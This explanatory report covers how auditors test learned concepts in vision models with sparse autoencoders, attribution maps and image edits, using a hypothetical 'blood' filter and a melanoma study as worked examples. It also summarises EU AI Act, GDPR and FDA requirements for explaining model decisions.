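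The experiment supports a narrower claim than Shams and colleagues' conclusion that the representations are not semantically meaningful. The changes were designed to mislead the model, using its own gradients, and random noise of the same size might have almost no effect. A model that classifies 81 per cent of ordinary eye photographs correctly must represent something related to the disease. But its vectors can also indicate a disease that isn't visible in the image, so a "disease" feature could fire on a healthy eye, correctly describing the model's state but not the patient's.

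Attribution maps can also fail by changing while the model's answer stays the same. Kim and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs. They made tiny changes to one photograph in each pair so that its map would look like the other's, while keeping the model's scores almost the same. The maps from several common methods, including Integrated Gradients and an older form of LRP, lost evidence for the correct category. The team's own method preserved the original map best. Some methods are therefore harder to manipulate than others. But the experiment mapped category scores in VGG16, a convolutional network, so it doesn't show how easily someone could manipulate an AttnLRP map of an SAE feature in a vision transformer.

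### What the doubts cost an auditor

Checking labels mainly takes people's time. An SAE can have a good average score even if the feature behind a particular decision is mislabelled, so the auditor has to test that feature's label on new images, preferably edited pairs. In medicine, this also takes a specialist who can recognise the finding. The work is manageable if the auditor first uses ablation to find the few features that affect the decision, and checks only those.

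Because SAE features can differ between training runs, the auditor should train several SAEs from different starting points, which takes more computing time, and check whether the important features, or groups of features, reappear. An auditor who finds no drain feature cannot conclude that the model ignores drains, because the SAE may have missed a rare feature, or another run might have found it. Erasing the drains from the X-rays avoids this problem because that test doesn't use an SAE.

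An auditor should choose the images and compute the maps independently, because a developer who supplies both could have altered the images to make the maps look reassuring. Hospital scans may otherwise carry little risk of deliberate manipulation, but people who upload banned pictures have a reason to deceive a filter. An audit of a filter should therefore include images that someone has altered to get past it.

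## How would an auditor use causal explanations, and what does the law require?

An audit of one learned concept starts with a claim about the model that a test could prove wrong. The auditor looks for features that might represent the concept, traces what in the image activates them, and writes down what should happen if the claim is true. Then the auditor changes the image and the features, compares the results with those of control changes, and repeats the test for the people and settings the model will be used with. The auditor has to write the prediction before seeing the result, because it is easy to find an interpretation that fits a known result.

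### Auditing a "blood" feature

Suppose a platform uses a vision transformer to remove violent pictures. The filter scores each upload from 0 to 100 and removes anything that scores 70 or more. The developer says that the filter responds to blood and not to other red things. The auditor turns this into a precise claim that recolouring the red things in harmless photographs should lower the average score by less than 5 points. That limit is a judgement, so the auditor and the platform agree on it before any test.

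To find candidate features, the auditor collects 500 harmless photographs that the filter removed and uses attribution patching to estimate how much each SAE feature raised the score. The auditor then ablates the top 20 features to check the estimates. One feature has by far the largest effect. It is labeled "blood", but labels are unreliable, so the auditor treats the label as a guess. Two more SAEs, trained from different starting values, contain a similar feature.

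In pictures of food, the feature's activation map is brightest at the rim of the plate, but its effective receptive field traces the activation to the tomato sauce. Sauce is red and shiny, like blood. If the feature responds to the colour, turning the sauce green should reduce its activation almost to zero. If it responds to wet, shiny surfaces, green sauce should activate it as strongly as red sauce does. The auditor records both predictions and turns the red sauce green in 400 new harmless photographs.

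| Change | Feature's activation | Average score | Photographs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 58 | 120 |
| Turn the sauce green | 0.8 | 34 | 14 |
| Recolour another object of the same size | 5.9 | 57 | 117 |
| Switch off the "blood" feature | 0 | 45 | 52 |
| Switch off another equally active feature | 6.0 | 58 | 119 |
| Turn the sauce green but hold the feature at 6.0 | 6.0 | 46 | 55 |

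Turning the sauce green lowers the score by 24 points, while recolouring something else lowers it by 1, so the feature responds to the sauce's colour and the developer's claim is false.

Switching the feature off lowers the score by only 13 points. Holding it at its old value while the sauce is green restores 12 of the 24 points. Both results suggest that the feature accounts for about half of the effect. The rest must reach the score through features the auditor has not found, or through the part of the model's vectors that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If a developer switched off the "blood" feature, the filter would still wrongly remove 52 of the 400 photographs. It would also miss more real violence. Suppose it catches 184 of 200 photographs of serious injuries with the feature on and 131 with it off. Retraining the filter on photographs of harmless red things is a better repair.

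The auditor also has to ask who is likely to upload harmless red pictures. Many brides in India and China wear red. Suppose the filter removes 48 of 300 wedding photographs with red dresses and 3 of 300 with white ones. The two sets of weddings may also differ in lighting or decorations, so the auditor recolours the red dresses white, and the filter then removes 5 of those 300. The colour of the dress therefore causes most of the difference. The auditor repeats the test on night-time pictures, screenshots and heavily compressed files, because the platform receives these too. When nobody can edit an attribute in the image, such as a patient's age, the matched test is an alternative.

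### What 300 images without a failure prove

Suppose the developer retrains the filter, and it removes none of 300 new wedding photographs. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in 300 independent photographs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that still gives a 5 per cent chance of this result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so at 95 per cent confidence, the filter could still wrongly remove about 1 per cent of such photographs. On a platform that receives a million of them a year, that is 10,000 people's pictures. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 photographs without a failure. A useful approximation is 3 divided by the number of images.

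The photographs also have to be independent. If the 300 come from 30 weddings, and pictures of the same wedding tend to pass or fail together, the sample provides little more information than 30 independent images would. In the worst case, the limit rises to about 9.5 per cent. The calculation covers only pictures like those in the sample, not images that someone has altered to get past the filter.

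A causal explanation helps the auditor choose what to sample, although it does not change this arithmetic. An auditor who knows that redness caused the errors can collect 300 pictures each of red clothes, red food and red paint instead of 900 random uploads, few of which would contain much red.

### SemanticLens and the melanoma classifier

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool for audits of this kind. For each neuron in a model, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most, crops them to the relevant part, and uses a separate model such as CLIP to turn each crop into a vector. The average of these vectors represents the neuron. Because CLIP also turns text into vectors, an auditor can type "palm tree" and find the neurons that match.

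The auditor writes one list of valid concepts for a category and another of spurious ones. For each list, neuron k receives the score

aₖ = max over c of [cos(v_c, vₖ) − cos(v₀, vₖ)]

where vₖ is the neuron's vector, v_c is the vector for concept c on the list, and v₀ is the vector for an empty text. A neuron with a positive score on the spurious list needs attention if it also contributes strongly to the model's answers. A person inspects the important neurons that match neither list. This last group matters because a search for expected concepts alone would miss them.

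The team audited a convolutional VGG-16 that separates melanoma from other skin conditions. They took their valid concepts from dermatologists' ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving). The spurious ones included hairs, plasters, rulers and reddened skin. They found one neuron each for rulers, blue plasters and red skin. Attribution suggested that the model used red skin and plasters strongly as evidence for "other", and rulers slightly more for "melanoma".

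Dreyer and colleagues then tried two repairs. They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output, and separately retrained the model on images to which they had randomly added such artefacts. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on clean images, with accuracy on melanomas rising from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent. To test whether the model still used the artefacts, the team pasted rulers and plasters from real photographs into clean images, or tinted the images red. Only retraining made the model much less sensitive to these changes. Removing neurons hardly helped, and a red tint still lowered the pruned model's accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20 per cent.

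An auditor who checked only clean accuracy would have approved the pruned model. Information about the artefacts probably also reached the output through unlabelled neurons, as in the invented "blood" example.

The red-skin neuron's contribution also did not predict the effect of the red tint. The neuron had seemed to support "other", but the tint caused errors on non-melanoma images. Because the model has only two categories, these errors mean that the tint pushed the images towards "melanoma". This may be because the tint changed the lesion as well as the skin around it, and colour is a real sign of melanoma.

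Another of their tests shows why auditors should combine cues. A ResNet-50 had neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people that contributed to its score for "ox". When the team generated pictures with just one of these cues and no ox, the model's scores separated them from real ox pictures with an AUC above 0.98. With all three cues, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five answers for more than half of the pictures.

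SemanticLens is harder to apply to vision transformers. Its image-cropping method was not available for them, so the team cropped with enlarged activation maps instead. If a feature is not localised, the crop could show a bare wall instead of the evidence. Neurons in vision transformers also scored lower for clarity than those in ResNets. The tool can use SAE features in place of neurons, and an auditor could crop with effective receptive fields, but the team did not test this combination.

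### What each level of access allows

Auditors need permission to run these tests, but developers often let outsiders see only a model's answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this black-box access from white-box access to the model's internals, and from access to its training data and documents. The table applies these distinctions to image models.

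| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Scores only | Edit images and compare scores, run KernelSHAP, search for failures by trial and error |
| Gradients as well | Use Integrated Gradients on the category score, search efficiently for tiny changes that fool the model |
| Weights and activations | Train SAEs, trace features, ablate and steer them, fine-tune the model |
| Training data and documents | Find where a shortcut came from, choose tests that the developer has not already run |

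Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because there are too many possible inputs to test. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers on them without fixing the underlying problem. Black-box tests also don't let the auditor examine parts of a system separately. If a platform removes a photograph, for example, the auditor may not be able to tell from the whole system's scores whether the vision model or a separate list of banned images was responsible.

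They also think that a model's internals can provide evidence that it does not use an attribute. If no classifier can recover the attribute from the model's vectors, the model is unlikely to be using it. The argument is sound, but it will rarely rule out such use in medical image models, which usually encode attributes such as age and sex. The auditor still has to test whether the model uses those attributes.

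*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, show how the system itself behaves, and carry fewer risks than tests that require more access. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest.

The examples above support using scores and weights for different tasks. The sauce-recolouring test needed only scores and refuted the developer's claim. In the melanoma study, access to neurons produced the suspects, but edited images and the model's answers showed that pruning had failed. An auditor who already suspects a particular cue can therefore do a lot with scores. Weights help most in finding cues that nobody suspected and in working out why a repair failed. They can also lead an auditor to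 a convincing but incomplete explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, lists false confidence from partial understanding among the research's risks.

Developers worry that auditors could leak a model or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can run white-box tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. They compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. Financial auditors already handle confidential records under contracts and legal penalties. However, a flexible interface may return enough numbers for someone to reconstruct the weights, and designing such an interface remains an open research problem.

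### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their use. Since 2 February 2025, its Article 5 has banned the sale and use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. They also interpret the exceptions narrowly, so the safety exception does not allow an employer to monitor general stress levels.

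The Act does not count pain or tiredness as emotions, so the ban does not cover a camera that detects when a lorry driver is sleepy. It also does not cover software that reports that someone is smiling without inferring that they are happy.

This ban depends on what people use a system for, and it does not require any explanation of the model. Using a system to infer sadness in staff would still be illegal even if the employer could prove that it relies entirely on frowns and tears. A "sadness" feature inside a general vision model does not break the rule by itself.

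The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) revised the Act and added a ban that makes image filters more important. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not offer systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban includes systems that lack reasonable safeguards when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. The regulation mentions content classifiers and filters as possible safeguards, and the test is whether they prevent the images or sufficiently reduce the risk. A provider has to show that its filter works, but not which cues it uses.

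### Duties for high-risk systems

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is usually legal but counts as high-risk. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is also high-risk if the device needs a third-party assessment. The 2026 revision postponed the main duties for both groups because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to emotion recognition and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices and other regulated products. Annex III does not list ordinary upload filters.

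Providers will have to check their data for bias, document how the system works, and test its accuracy and robustness. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 14 requires human supervisors to be able to interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available. Neither article mentions causes inside the model. Tested error rates, clear instructions and a list of known weaknesses could plausibly satisfy both articles, although the unfinished standards may require more.

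These duties will not apply to many existing systems at first. If a provider put a device model on the market before the relevant date, the European Parliament and Council exempt it until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The revision also affects tests on different groups of people, which often require data on race or health. Article 4a lets providers and deployers process such data to detect bias when it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. But it forbids them to share the data with other parties on this basis, so a hospital could run the tests itself, but an outside auditor would apparently need another legal ground to see the records.

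The Act treats access to a model's weights as a last resort. Under Annex VII, a notified body (an organisation that assesses products before sale) can request the trained model and its parameters if it needs them to assess conformity and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. An assessor who follows this order would start with documents and tests of the output, much as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* recommends.

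### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the Act gives some people a right to an explanation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

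Article 86 requires less than a causal account of the model. An organisation could say that an emotion score contributed to a refusal, alongside a written application and an interview, without knowing what in the face produced the score. It may not be able to find out, since it often has no access to the model's weights. If an AI device misreads a patient's scan, the patient usually has no right under Article 86, because medical devices come under Annex I.

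The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed to December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives a different right to people whose photographs a platform removes. The platform must give them reasons and say whether it used automated means. The statement "Our system detected graphic violence" might meet that requirement even if the system had actually responded to a red dress in the photograph.

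The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring causal explanations. Its relevant provisions apply to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. The credit company then gave her information that suggested her credit was good. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data.

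The court ruled that neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A circuit of 162 features would probably fail for the same reason. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For an image, the company might say, "The filter would have kept this photograph if the dress had been white." The company can test this causal claim about the input by editing the photograph, without identifying the features between input and output. But the explanation must describe what the system actually did, so a plausible but untested heat map would be a risky answer.

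Companies cannot withhold information simply by citing trade secrets. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), they must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. This could let a court's expert run the tests on a secret image model without making its weights public.

The ruling will not apply to many medical decisions, because a doctor usually makes the final decision. But an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA*, held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. The same rule might therefore apply to a clinic that always followed its model's score.

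### Medical devices in the United States

For software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the maker to describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limitations. The label must summarise the performance tests, including results broken down by relevant confounders, such as disease stage and imaging equipment. For a collapsed lung detector, separate results with and without a chest drain would fit this requirement well, although the rule does not mention drains. The rule does not require proof of which learned features cause an answer.

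The FDA's guidance goes slightly further. In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles recommend telling users about a device's intended use, development and performance and, when available, its logic, meaning how it reached a result. They are not binding, and "when available" allows for devices whose logic nobody knows. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended reporting performance for different groups of patients and offered a model card, a short standard summary, for the label.

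Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. This exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a vision transformer that reads X-rays remains under FDA control however well its maker can explain it.
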